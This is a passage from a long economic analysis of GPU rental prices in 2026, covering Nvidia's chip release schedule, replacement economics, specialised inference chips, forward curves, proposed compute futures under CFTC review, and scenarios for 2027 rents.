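If the reports of unsold servers at the end of 2026 are right, however, some buyers lacked money or a powered site even though chips were available. A shortage of chips can exist alongside a shortage of sites or money, because different companies often hold the available chips, sites and loans. A hyperscaler with an empty building may be waiting for Rubins while a neocloud that has been offered Blackwells cannot finance a building.

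A faster switch to Rubin could increase computing capacity even if memory and power were both limited. Suppose there is enough HBM for a million GPUs with 288 GB each. If Nvidia makes 500,000 B300s and 500,000 Rubins instead of 800,000 B300s and 200,000 Rubins, the GPUs' combined memory bandwidth is 33% higher, but they need about 6% more power. If the extra power is not available, operators can install only 945,000 of them, which still have 26% more bandwidth than the million GPUs in the original mix.

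The calculation treats the memory in the two chips as interchangeable, but the B300 uses an older type, and memory makers cannot convert their production immediately. The calculation also measures only bandwidth, so it applies more to generating answers than to training. For generating answers, a faster rollout would lower the cost of a token whether chips or sites were scarcer. The rollout would lower the rent of older GPUs only if enough Rubins reached the customers who now rent those GPUs, and in November 2026 most of the available Rubins were still at a few large clouds.

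## How inference demand changes which chips are built and when they are replaced

New chips affect rental prices, but rental prices and inference demand can also affect when new chips appear. Companies that earn money from every token want better chips sooner, while a supplier that can sell every chip of its old design has less reason to rush out a new one.

### From two years to one

Nvidia released Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell two years apart. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Roadmap Hints At An Annual GPU Architecture Release Cadence* reported signs of a faster schedule in slides Nvidia showed investors in October 2023. Huang confirmed it in May 2024, telling investors "We're on a one-year rhythm," according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA will now release new GPU architecture every year*. In June he announced Blackwell Ultra, which became the B300, for 2025 and Rubin for 2026 (King and Savov, 2024).

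Nvidia's reasons for releasing new chips every year have changed. In May 2024, Huang talked about the race to train models, in which "getting started three months earlier is everything", according to The Stack. Inference then accounted for about 40% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. In June he described the annual schedule as a general philosophy of building a whole data centre and selling its parts every year, according to Data Center Dynamics. In March 2025 he said that a published roadmap lets customers plan their infrastructure, according to VentureBeat. By March 2026 his main argument was about how many tokens a site can produce from a fixed supply of power.

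Nvidia announced its yearly schedule for new chip generations four months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models cannot have been the original cause of that schedule. Ordinary inference may have contributed, since it already brought in a large share of Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia still introduces new architectures every two years, with Blackwell in 2024, Rubin in 2026 and Feynman planned for 2028. Huang nevertheless promised a "brand new architecture" every year in his March 2026 keynote, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). The upgrades between architectures have become larger. The H200 was an H100 with better memory, while Nvidia advertised Blackwell Ultra as 1.5 times as fast as Blackwell and originally designed Rubin Ultra with twice as many processor dies as Rubin.

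### Why inference demand favours early releases

A company that sells tokens from a site with limited power earns more if its chips produce more tokens per watt. *GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reconstructs Huang's argument for replacing Hopper. A megawatt of Hoppers would produce 2 million tokens a second and bring in over $500 million a year, while a megawatt of GB200s would produce 9.2 million tokens a second and bring in over $2.5 billion a year. Lockwood thought Huang's arithmetic didn't add up but that the general conclusion was sound.

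The Hopper figure implies a price of about $8 per million tokens. At $0.75, the average price of Anthropic's tokens in late November 2026, the Hoppers would bring in $47 million and the GB200s $218 million. The gain is still large, but the output figures are hard to rely on. A year later, Huang's starting point for a gigawatt was 2 million tokens a second, a thousandth of the earlier output per watt. Output depends so heavily on the model and the response speed that comparisons mean little unless those conditions are the same.

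Huang also calculated that a gigawatt of Rubins would earn five times as much as a gigawatt of Blackwells, if the owner divided the power equally among four services, from a free one to an expensive, very fast one. This assumes token prices remain constant as output grows. If competition cut prices by 80%, five times the output would bring in the same revenue. A company would still want Rubins early, because it could sell at the old prices until its competitors caught up. Competitors that kept their Blackwells would have to sell the same number of tokens at the lower price.

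Newer chips also cost less for the work they do. Nishball and colleagues found that a GB300 could produce about 17 times as many tokens as an H100 using 8-bit numbers, while its total cost of ownership was only about 70% higher, so each token cost about a tenth as much. They estimated the capital cost at $37.40 per watt for a GB300 system and $38.10 per watt for a Rubin system, although Rubin's performance per watt is more than twice as high. Rubin is therefore the obvious choice for a buyer filling a new site, if it is available.

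Growing demand also makes frequent releases easier to afford. NVIDIA reported operating expenses, which include research and development, of $9.2 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026. These expenses were 57% higher than a year earlier, but they fell from 10% of revenue to 8% because revenue grew faster.

Nvidia's largest customers could also catch up during a pause. The top five hyperscalers account for 60% of its business, according to Huang, and several of them design their own AI chips.

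### Why a shortage can slow the change

In March 2026, Huang said, "You couldn't find a GPU if you tried." When GPUs are that scarce, a supplier can sell its existing design without the risks of a new one. Suppose a factory can make either 100 chips of the old design, of which 95 work, or 100 of the new design, of which 70 work at first. The new chip has to sell for 36% more to bring in the same revenue.

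Scarce wafers give Nvidia a reason to keep producing Blackwell alongside Rubin. Nishball and colleagues expected orders for TSMC's 3-nanometre production to exceed its capacity in the second half of 2026. Rubin uses this process, but Blackwell uses an older one, so Nvidia can make Blackwells without taking wafers from Rubin. Huang planned to produce Blackwell-based GB300 racks and Rubin racks at the same time.

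A memory shortage is a reason to switch from the B300 to Rubin sooner, because Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth with the same amount of HBM. However, memory makers need time to convert their production.

The shortage has also affected chip designs. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reports that Nvidia is moving Rubin Ultra from 12-layer memory stacks to 8-layer ones. If the layers stay the same size, each stack holds a third less memory. Bandwidth doesn't have to fall, because it depends on the number and speed of the connections to the stack.

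Demand has so far had little visible effect on release dates. Rubin arrived in the year Nvidia had announced, and the dates for its successors have not changed, as Kerravala reports. Because designing a chip takes years, the 2026 shortage could change specifications and production volumes much sooner than it could speed up the release of a new architecture.

### The durable-goods argument

In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), the economist Ronald Coase considered a company that is the only seller of a durable product. Once it has sold to the customers who will pay the most, it can earn more by cutting the price and selling to everyone else. Customers expect the cut, so they refuse to pay the high price. In the extreme case, the price falls immediately to the competitive level. Coase suggested that the company could avoid this by leasing its product or by committing not to sell more later.

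Later economists applied the argument to new models, which reduce the value of old ones much as a price cut does. Suppose a GPU earns its owner $20,000 a year for three years. Ignoring interest, a buyer would pay up to $60,000 for it. If the buyer expects a better chip to halve those earnings after the first year, the GPU is worth only $40,000. Nvidia could charge $20,000 more if it could convince buyers that no better chip would appear for three years.

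This argument gives Nvidia a reason to promise slow releases, but the promise would be hard to believe. Once Nvidia has sold the first chip, it would gain by breaking the promise, because releasing a better chip brings in new revenue while most of the loss falls on the owners of the old one. Nvidia has done the opposite and publishes the dates of its next chips. Laptop Mag's *I'm the chief revenue destroyer* (2025) reports that Huang called himself the "chief revenue destroyer" when he compared Hopper unfavourably with Blackwell.

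The argument that news of a better chip reduces sales of the current one fits a sold-out supplier poorly. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Nvidia could raise the price of Rubin servers by about 40% and still leave customers with a good return. Suppose Nvidia charges $100,000 for a GPU that customers would buy at $140,000. If news of a better chip lowers the most they would pay to $120,000, they will still buy it. Nvidia would lose sales only if its price were already close to the most customers would pay.

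Orders in 2026 are consistent with this. In March, Huang said he saw at least $1 trillion of demand for Blackwell and Rubin through 2027, compared with the $500 billion through 2026 he had reported earlier. Customers had known about Rubin since 2024 but kept buying Blackwell. These are Nvidia's own figures, and the later one covers an extra year, but the GPU shortage is also evidence of strong demand.

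Coase's argument will matter more if supply catches up, particularly because Nvidia now bears part of the loss when old chips lose value. In the earlier example of its guarantee to neoclouds, a GB300 rents for $6.75 an hour and Nvidia receives 40% of the amount above $3.68, or $1.23. If a new generation cut the rent to $4.75, Nvidia's share would fall to $0.43, and it would receive about $7,000 less a year for each GPU in constant use. The guarantees therefore give Nvidia some of the incentives of a company that leases its products. It would still have little reason to delay a new generation if customers could get an equally good chip from a rival.

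### When an owner should replace working chips

At a site with no spare power, the yearly gain from replacing old chips is

gain = power × hours × (new rent per kilowatt-hour − old rent per kilowatt-hour).

The owner compares the gain over the new chips' useful life with their price minus the resale value of the old chips. Electricity costs cancel out because the site uses the same amount either way.

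Nvidia rates the H100 and H200 at up to 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000. The table shows rental prices from late November 2026 divided by these ratings. It leaves out the power used by cooling and the rest of the machine, which adds roughly the same proportion to each chip's power use.

| Chip | Power | Index | Rent per hour | Rent per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | Silicon Data | $3.08 | $4.40 |
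| B200 | 1,000 W | Silicon Data | $7.21 | $7.21 |
| H200 | 700 W | Ornn | $6.53 | $9.33 |
| B200 | 1,000 W | Ornn | $9.07 | $9.07 |

Replacing H100s with B200s raises the income from each kilowatt-hour by 64%, according to Silicon Data's figures. Ornn's figures show a 3% drop when B200s replace H200s, so the owner would lose money by switching even if the B200s were free. The results differ partly because the H200 has more memory than the H100 and partly because the indexes differ. The rent an owner expects to contract for is a better basis for the decision than either index, since it may be well below both.

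A site with one megawatt of chip power can run either 1,429 H100s or 1,000 B200s. At Silicon Data's rents, the H100s bring in $4,400 an hour and the B200s $7,210. If customers rent the chips 90% of the time, the difference is $22 million a year. At an illustrative $50,000 each, the B200s cost $50 million. The next table shows how long they take to pay for themselves at different H100 rents, if the B200's rent stays at $7.21 and the owner cannot sell the old chips.

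| H100 rent | Extra income per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $34 million | 1.5 years |
| $3.08 | $22 million | 2.3 years |
| $4.00 | $12 million | 4.2 years |
| $5.05 | None | Never |

A higher rent for the old chip therefore delays replacement only if it rises relative to the new chip's rent. If a shortage raised both rents by 50%, the gain from replacement would also rise by 50%, and replacement would pay off sooner, provided the owner could still get B200s at the same price.

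Reselling the old H100s would cover most of the cost of the B200s. At $27,500 each, the middle of Barkr's March price range, the H100s would bring in $39 million. The owner would have to add $11 million, which it would recover in about six months. However, buyers need power to run the H100s, so few would pay that much if sites everywhere were full. Any H100s that are sold would go to another site and continue to add to the supply of computing, so replacement at one site does not mean that any chips are retired.

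The owner also loses rent during the work. Two months without it would cost about $6 million at the H100's current rate and add three months to the payback time. Nvidia keeps some machines compatible to make replacement easier. The GB300 has the same footprint and electrical specifications as the GB200, according to NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Huang said that customers could also use the existing rack design for Rubin, and that an installation that had taken two days now took two hours.

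A compatible rack doesn't provide more power. Nishball and colleagues put the maximum power of a GB300 at 1,400 watts and of a Rubin at 2,300. If a GB300 rents for $12 an hour, as SemiAnalysis assumed in November, a Rubin has to rent for $19.71 to earn as much per kilowatt-hour. That falls to $14.29 using the earlier estimates for everything on the site, which were 2.1 kilowatts for a GB300 and 2.5 for a Rubin. Customers could afford either rent for work limited entirely by memory bandwidth, since Rubin's 2.4-fold advantage would justify paying up to $28.80. If Rubins became plentiful enough to rent for $12, the GB300's rent would probably fall too. If it stayed at $12, an owner would have no reason to replace the GB300s.

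SpaceX was looking for new tenants for its H200s, which fits this reasoning. At $5 an hour, an H200 earns $7.14 per kilowatt-hour. A Blackwell at SpaceX's reduced rent of $10 to $12 an hour earns $7.14 to $8.57 per kilowatt-hour if it uses 1,400 watts, so SpaceX would gain little by replacing the H200s with Blackwells.

An AI lab may want to switch earlier than a company that rents out chips would, because the lab compares chips by how many tokens they can produce. A GB300 produces 17 times as many tokens as an H100 and uses twice the power, so the lab gets about 8.5 times as many tokens per watt. Nishball and colleagues attribute part of the rise in Anthropic's profit margins to its replacement of Hoppers with Blackwells. A lab that rents its Hoppers can let the lease end, and the chips then go to customers who care less about the newest models or cannot get Blackwells.

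### Separate chips for prompts and answers

Inference demand has also changed what Nvidia builds. In July 2026 Nvidia described features of Rubin designed for inference (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*). It has gone further by designing chips that handle only part of inference. Prefill mainly needs arithmetic and decode mainly needs memory bandwidth, so a chip that does both often leaves expensive arithmetic capacity or memory bandwidth unused.

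Rubin CPX is a GPU for prefill. Nvidia originally designed it to use 128 GB of GDDR7, the cheaper and slower memory used in graphics cards, and to share a rack with ordinary Rubins. That design would have added inference capacity without using HBM, the scarcest input.

Nvidia has reportedly changed the design of the Rubin CPX a great deal. According to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, cited by 李 in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, Nvidia has revived the project, which many people thought it had abandoned. In Kuo's account, the new CPX has 168 GB of HBM4, nearly the arithmetic speed of an ordinary Rubin and the same maximum power of 2,300 watts. It comes in its own racks, sold in units of 64 GPUs, and uses slower connections between chips to reduce the cost. Kuo expects production to start in the first quarter of 2027. Schilling, in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*, also reports the switch from GDDR7 to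 HBM4 and an early 2027 date.

According to Kuo, Nvidia recommends one CPX for each Rubin. The CPX processes the prompt, builds the KV cache and sends it over the network to the Rubin, which generates the answer. Kuo estimates that prompts and their caches account for more than half of the inference workload. This is plausible for agents, which process far more text than they generate, although reusing a cache saved from an earlier request can remove most of the prompt processing.

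The CPX's switch to HBM4 greatly reduces its benefit for chip supply. A CPX and a Rubin together need 456 GB of HBM, compared with 576 GB for two Rubins. The memory for a million Rubins could instead go into 632,000 Rubins and 632,000 CPXs, which is 26% more chips but also requires 26% more power. If power is the limit, each CPX replaces a Rubin, and the customer gains only if the CPX is cheaper or better at prefill.

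For the other stage, decode, Nvidia turned to Groq, a company that designed chips for fast inference. Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia had acquired the team behind the chips and licensed the technology. A Groq chip stores data in SRAM, very fast memory built into the processor. Each chip has 500 MB of it, so holding the 500 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6 would take about 1,000 Groq chips, compared with two Rubins.

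Nvidia combines Rubin and Groq chips. The Rubins process the prompt, store the KV cache and do the calculations that refer back to earlier tokens. The Groq chips hold the weights used in the remaining calculations for each new token. Huang advised customers with mostly high-volume work to use only Rubins. For programming and other work that justifies a high price for fast answers, he suggested devoting about 25% of the data centre to Groq chips. Nvidia advertises up to 35 times as much output at these high speeds, but this is its own figure for the kind of work that suits the chips best.

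Samsung manufactures the Groq chips, so they do not use TSMC's scarce wafers. They also store their data on the processor instead of in HBM. This makes them the most likely of the specialised designs to add to total supply, although they still need power that could run GPUs.

### Chips designed by customers

Google and Amazon design their own chips mainly to reduce what they pay Nvidia. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, a chip sells for about four times what it costs to produce. A cloud company that made its own chip for the same production cost would pay a quarter of Nvidia's price, excluding design costs. Even if the chip were half as fast, the hardware for each token would cost half as much as with Nvidia's chip.

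The saving is smaller when power is scarce, because a chip that is half as fast and uses the same power produces half as many tokens from the site. Huang put the cost of an empty one-gigawatt site at about $40 billion over 15 years, or $0.76 an hour for each of 400,000 Rubins. He argued that this makes an inferior chip too expensive even if it is free. That is true only when the owner can get enough of the better chip, since an owner with an empty site and no Rubins would accept free H100s that rent for $3 an hour.

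OpenAI is also developing a chip. In early December 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to put its "Jalapeño" chips in an SB Energy data centre. The talks suggest that OpenAI intends to use the chip at some scale, but they don't indicate how many GPUs it could replace.

Nvidia has responded partly by selling technology to companies that build their own chips. The *Business* section of Nvidia's annual report describes NVLink Fusion, which lets customers connect custom processors to Nvidia's systems. Nvidia can then earn money from the networking even when it loses a GPU sale.

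### The effect on rents for general GPUs

Specialised and custom chips lower GPU rents by taking over work that GPUs would have done. They can also raise rents, because they use wafers, memory, packaging or power that could have gone to GPUs. The next table uses the earlier model of rents and assumes that these chips take over 10% of GPU demand.

| Effect on the stock of GPUs | Change in rent, e = 0.8 | Change in rent, e = 0.4 |
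|---|---|---|
| No GPUs displaced | −12% | −23% |
| 5% fewer GPUs | −7% | −13% |
| 10% fewer GPUs | None | None |

Groq chips may be closest to the first row, at sites with spare power. Custom chips are probably nearer the last row, because Google's and Amazon's chips compete with Nvidia's for the same TSMC wafers. Nishball and colleagues say that these supply limits push buyers such as Anthropic towards Nvidia. The redesigned CPX falls between the two, depending on whether memory or power is scarcer.

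The effect also depends on which customers leave. In the earlier example, there are 100 H100s. Training customers want 60 of them at up to $3.61, and customers serving Qwen3-Coder want 80 at up to $2.61. If specialised chips take over the work of 30 of those 80, the remaining customers still fill every H100 and the rent stays at $2.61. If they take over the work of 50, ten H100s have no customer, and competition between owners could push the rent down towards the cost of running the chips. So rents can hold steady for some time while specialised chips spread, then fall quickly.

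There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are. GPU rents rose in 2026 even though Google's and Amazon's chips already supplied much of the computing power that Nvidia's did not, but this shows only that there were too few alternatives to prevent a shortage. The model implies that rents would have been 1.9 to 3.6 times as high if all non-Nvidia chips had suddenly disappeared and their users had turned to Nvidia's chips, which supplied 60% of the world's computing power. This range greatly overstates the other chips' effect on rents, because without them Nvidia could have bought many of the same wafers and made more GPUs.

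A fall in the B300's premium over the B200 could be an early sign that specialised chips are taking over much of inference, because the B300's extra memory is most useful for that work. The premium was about 20% on Ornn's index in the week of 24 November 2026 and 14% in the implied rents for 28 November. These readings differ too much to show a gradual change, and the redesigned CPX had not yet entered production.

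## Forecasts of rents for 2027 and beyond

A company deciding in December 2026 whether to rent GPUs for one year or two needs a rough estimate of rents in 2028. It can infer one from the contracts other customers are signing, or estimate how fast demand and the stock of chips will grow.

### How contract prices imply future rents

Suppose a provider offers a B200 at $8 an hour for 12 months or $7 an hour for 24 months. The longer contract implies a rent of $6 in the second year, because $8 and $6 average $7. The shorter contract makes sense only for a customer who expects to renew for less than $6.

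In general, if a contract of m months costs R₁ an hour and a longer one of n months costs R₂, the implied rent for the months between them is

(n × R₂ − m × R₁) ÷ (n − m).

Repeating this for successive contract lengths gives a forward curve. The formula leaves out interest. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the implied rent in the example would be $5.90, because money paid in the second year is worth less than money paid in the first.

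Silicon Data began selling such a curve for the A100, H100 and B200 in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026), the curve shows the price of a contract signed today and the future rents it implies, which the company calls the industry's "collective expectation" of on-demand prices. That description is too strong, because contract prices also depend on what each side will pay for certainty.

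### Why a forward curve is not a pure forecast

Owners often accept less per hour for a longer commitment because they don't have to look for new customers as often and can borrow more cheaply. Suppose everyone expects the B200 to keep renting for $7.21 an hour, and owners give a 5% discount for a one-year contract and 10% for two years. The contracts then cost $6.85 and $6.49 an hour, which implies a rent of $6.13 for the second year. The curve therefore shows rent falling 15%, even though everyone expects it to stay the same.

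Real contracts suggest that this discount is large. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues put the rent of a GB300 at $6.75 on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year contract. If the one-year rent fell by the same percentage each year, it would have to fall by about 22% a year to average $4.00 over the six years, and would reach $2.00 in the sixth. But owners who rent by the year bear the risk of lower prices, so they should earn more on average. If they require 10% more, or $4.40, the one-year rent would have to fall by only about 17% a year, and would reach about $2.60 in the sixth year.

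The reward for bearing this risk may be even larger. In the same analysis, a neocloud renting out GPUs by the year without a guarantee from Nvidia earns up to 40.7% a year, even under the assumption that rents fall. Elsewhere, SemiAnalysis puts the return on a typical GB300 project at 15.6%.

A shortage can push the curve up. SiliconANGLE reports that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental in spring 2026, because some companies paid extra to be sure of getting GPUs. The rents implied by those contracts would be higher than the rents customers expected.

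GPU-hours can't be stored, so storage doesn't tie future GPU rents to current ones as it does with oil prices. An oil trader who thinks the forward price is too high can buy oil today, store it and sell it for later delivery, which brings the forward price and the current price closer together.

The contracts also have to be comparable. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the neocloud IREN earns over $20 million a year per megawatt on recent three-year contracts, but $9.7 million on a five-year contract with Microsoft. Per megawatt, three years at the first price bring in more than $60 million and five years at the second bring in $48.5 million, so the implied rent for the fourth and fifth years is negative. The two prices must reflect different market conditions or terms, so a curve built from them would be meaningless.

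### The record of Silicon Data's curve

Silicon Data's curve for November 2025 implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. In late November 2026, the company's index was $7.21, 84% higher. A customer who had waited a year to rent 64 B200s, expecting to pay $3.91, would have paid about $1.85 million a year more than planned.

Discounts for commitment cannot explain an error of this size. Even if they had lowered the implied rent by 20%, the expected rent would have been $4.89, still a third below the actual rent. The people signing contracts in late 2025 evidently did not foresee the shortage. One forecast for one chip can't show whether the curve is usually too low, but it does show how wide the range of outcomes is.

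At the start of December 2026, Silicon Data's rates for the B200 were $6.72 at 12 months and $5.99 at 24 months. If these are implied future rents, rents would fall 7% below the current index in one year and 17% below it in two. If they are prices for 12-month and 24-month contracts, the implied rent for the second year is $5.26, which is 27% below the index.

In both cases the curve slopes downward, which is some evidence that few customers expect rents to keep climbing steeply. If many did, they would bid up two-year contracts until those cost more than one-year contracts. It is unclear from the slope how much of the decline reflects an expected fall in rents and how much is a discount for commitment. The slope is also weak evidence of a coming glut, since a B200 at $5.99 would still rent for more than twice the $2.80 that the cheapest providers charged in autumn 2025.

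### Futures on GPU rents

Futures would let companies trade on these expectations in public. In May 2026, CME Group (2026) announced that it would launch a futures market for computing with Silicon Data. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for the H100 and one for the B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month. Customers could trade contracts for each of the next 36 months.

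Under these contracts, one side pays the other in cash for the difference between the agreed price and an index, and neither delivers computing. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the indexes are Silicon Data's measures of on-demand rents at neoclouds, excluding hyperscalers.

A start-up that will need 64 B200s in June 2027 could buy 64 June contracts at, for example, $6.72. If they settle at $9, the start-up receives about $107,000, which offsets its higher rent. If they settle at $5, it pays about $80,000 but rents its GPUs more cheaply. Its net cost is $6.72 per GPU-hour in both cases, as long as its own rent moves with the index.

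H100 futures protect a company against rising rents only if the index they settle against rises too, and it often doesn't. In March 2026, prices for one-year H100 contracts rose by 13% while Silicon Data's index barely moved. A company that had bought futures before signing such a contract would have received almost nothing to offset the increase.

Neoclouds could sell futures to protect themselves against lower rents. Lenders could do the same to offset a fall in the value of the GPUs that secure their loans, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). But the futures extend only three years ahead, so for a five-year loan like CoreWeave's from August, they would at first cover the years when customer contracts already protect the lender.

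Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, expects futures to make GPUs cheaper to finance (Kutler, 2026). This is plausible, since a neocloud that borrows at 10% instead of 5.62% needs rents about 11% higher to earn the same margin. If futures closed half of that gap in interest rates, rents could be about 5% lower. Wilson has a commercial interest, because DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts that settle against Silicon Data's indexes. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's founder, makes the narrower claim that futures let a company separate price risk from its other business risks but cannot repair weak demand.

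### The regulator's objections

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, requires exchanges to list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. A cash-settled contract needs a reliable, public and timely index, and enough trading in the underlying market. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives several preliminary reasons to doubt that GPU rentals meet these conditions. Companies negotiate most prices privately, prices for the same chip vary by provider, region and contract, and a few large participants may have considerable power over prices.

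The CFTC asks whether a provider could move an index by changing its posted price, or by offering its GPUs on one marketplace instead of another. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 20 providers' posted prices, and one provider holds 20,000 futures contracts that gain when the index rises. If it raises its price by $1, the index rises by 5 cents and the contracts gain $730,000. If the higher price leaves 500 of its B200s idle for a day, it loses about $87,000 in rent. Silicon Data uses far more than 20 prices, so a single price change would move its index less, but a large provider may supply many of those prices.

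Outside critics share this concern. Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of the start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that indexes of on-demand and short-term rentals are likely to be manipulated, because the samples are small and it takes little money to move the price. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thinks the futures are useful in principle but warns that related companies could trade with each other to create the appearance of demand. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) reports both views.

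The CFTC has not rejected the contracts, and its request also describes futures as a possible way to manage risk and discover prices. It cites a White House plan that recommends a better financial market for computing. It also compares computing with electricity, which has a futures market even though buyers cannot store either one in large commercial quantities. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the CFTC is also considering perpetual futures, which have no expiry date.

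The review has taken longer than CME hoped:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | CME and Silicon Data announce their plans |
| 11 August | CME publishes the terms, with trading to start on 5 October |
| 19 August | The CFTC asks for public comments |
| 21 September | The CFTC extends its review by 45 days, to 9 November |
| 20 October | The comment period ends |
| 4 November | CME agrees to a further 60 days |

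The second extension runs to about 8 January 2027, so trading cannot begin before then unless the CFTC finishes early. CME agreed to it on condition that no other regulated exchange lists a similar contract in the meantime. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi was offering a similar product. The CFTC received more than 100 responses to its request, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

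CME's condition matters because competitors are preparing their own contracts. Intercontinental Exchange and Architect plan to use different price benchmarks (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). Published B200 rents in early December differed by as much as $2.30 an hour, so two contracts for the same chip could settle about $1,700 apart. Traders might then split between the contracts, leaving each with less trading and a less reliable price.

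### How fast demand and supply are growing

Estimates of growth come from organisations with different interests, and they measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026 | Research group |
| Epoch AI | Token use grows about tenfold a year | Research group |
| You | Spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI | Researcher |
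| JPMorgan | Suppliers ship 61% more AI chips in 2026 than in 2025 | Investment bank |
| Nvidia | Its revenue grows by about 75% in its next fiscal year | Sells the chips |
| SemiAnalysis | Yearly AI investment is well above $2 trillion in 2028 | Sells price data and advises lenders |

Comparing tenfold token growth with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity greatly exaggerates the shortage. Providers did process those tokens, so the computation per token must have fallen through better software, reuse of stored input and smaller models. Epoch AI's figure of 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents implies that each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much work. At that rate of improvement, ten times as many tokens need 5.6 times as much computing. If a shift to smaller models also halved the work per token, they would need only 2.8 times as much.

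Rents give another way to estimate demand. In the price model used for 2026, an elasticity of 1 means that rent is proportional to demand divided by supply. One-year H100 rents rose by about 40% between October 2025 and April 2026, and autumn readings from other indexes were higher. If the rent of computing rose by 50% over the year while supply grew 2.6-fold, demand grew 3.9-fold (1.5 × 2.6).

Supply could grow faster in 2027 if Rubin arrives in large numbers, but 3.3-fold growth would be hard to achieve. When capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, the chips added that year make up 62% of the year-end total. For the total to grow 3.3-fold the next year, that year's new chips must add 3.7 times as much computing power as the previous year's did. If the number of chips added again rises by 61%, the average new chip must be about 2.3 times as powerful as the previous year's.

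A Rubin has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a B300. If the average chip added in 2026 was like a B300, almost every chip added in 2027 would have to be a Rubin. Even to repeat the 2.6-fold growth, about 44% of the new chips would have to be Rubins. The calculation is based only on bandwidth, and comparing chips by arithmetic speed would give a different share. It also leaves out older chips that owners retire.

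### Four scenarios for rents in 2027

The next table combines two rates of demand growth with two rates of supply growth, assuming an elasticity of 1. Demand either grows fourfold, roughly as it did over the past year, or its growth slows to 2.5-fold, which is an assumption. If Rubin is late, supply grows 2.6-fold, the rate Epoch AI measured for the past year. If Rubin is on time, supply grows 3.3-fold, which is close to the most that seems possible. The dollar figures apply each resulting change in rent to the H100's late-November price of $3.08.

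| Growth of demand | Rubin on time, supply 3.3-fold | Rubin late, supply 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | +21% ($3.73) | +54% ($4.74) |
| 2.5-fold | −24% ($2.33) | −4% ($2.96) |

The percentages are changes in the rent of a fixed amount of computing. They apply to an H100 only if its usefulness relative to newer chips doesn't change. If customers' work increasingly needs Rubin's extra bandwidth, the H100's rent will be lower than the table's percentages imply.

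Demand affects rents more than Rubin's timing does in these scenarios. Slower demand growth lowers the rent by 38% for a given supply, while Rubin arriving on time lowers it by 21% for a given demand. Silicon Data's 12-month rate of $6.72 for the B200, if it is a forecast, implies a 7% fall. A fall of that size would fit demand growing slightly more slowly than supply, but the curve's first public test is a reason not to rely heavily on that rate.

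The results also depend heavily on the elasticity:

| Scenario | e = 0.4 | e = 0.8 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 4-fold, Rubin late | +194% | +71% | +54% | +33% |
| Demand 4-fold, Rubin on time | +62% | +27% | +21% | +14% |
| Demand 2.5-fold, Rubin late | −9% | −5% | −4% | −3% |
| Demand 2.5-fold, Rubin on time | −50% | −29% | −24% | −17% |

Over a few weeks, customers can do little about a higher rent, so an elasticity of 0.4 or 0.8 may be realistic. Over a year, they can switch to smaller models, improve their software or cancel projects, so an elasticity of 1 or more is more reasonable for a forecast to the end of 2027, and rents are unlikely to nearly triple. In the most pessimistic case for owners, a 50% fall would reduce the H100's rent to about $1.54 an hour, slightly above the $1.45 needed to cover running costs and six-year depreciation, excluding interest.

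### The case for continued scarcity

Suppliers can't add much capacity in 2027 beyond what they have already planned, because new memory factories and substrate lines take too long to build. If demand grows fourfold again, rents rise even if Rubin arrives on time.

Rental contract terms also suggested scarcity well into 2026. In July, Nishball and colleagues still described a seller's market for short rentals. They forecast more than $11 trillion of AI investment between 2024 and 2029. Investment on that scale would make little sense if the companies expected demand to level off soon. However, their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to those companies and benefits from a growing market.

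Supply can grow quickly despite these limits. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when memory, packaging and power were all scarce. If it keeps growing at that rate, demand will have to grow by 160% a year to keep rents steady. Business spending on tokens stalled in autumn 2026, so it is uncertain whether customers will pay for that much growth. New labs can add to demand only while investors keep funding them.

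### The case for a glut

Much of the GPU supply for 2027 will arrive whether or not demand holds up, because Nvidia has already promised to buy many of the parts. This is a better reason to expect a glut than the most visible evidence, the reports of unsold servers and falling prices in late 2026, which The Information called a "sudden overhang of supply". If demand slowed in 2027, the stock of GPUs would still grow rapidly, as in the scenario where rents fall by 24%.

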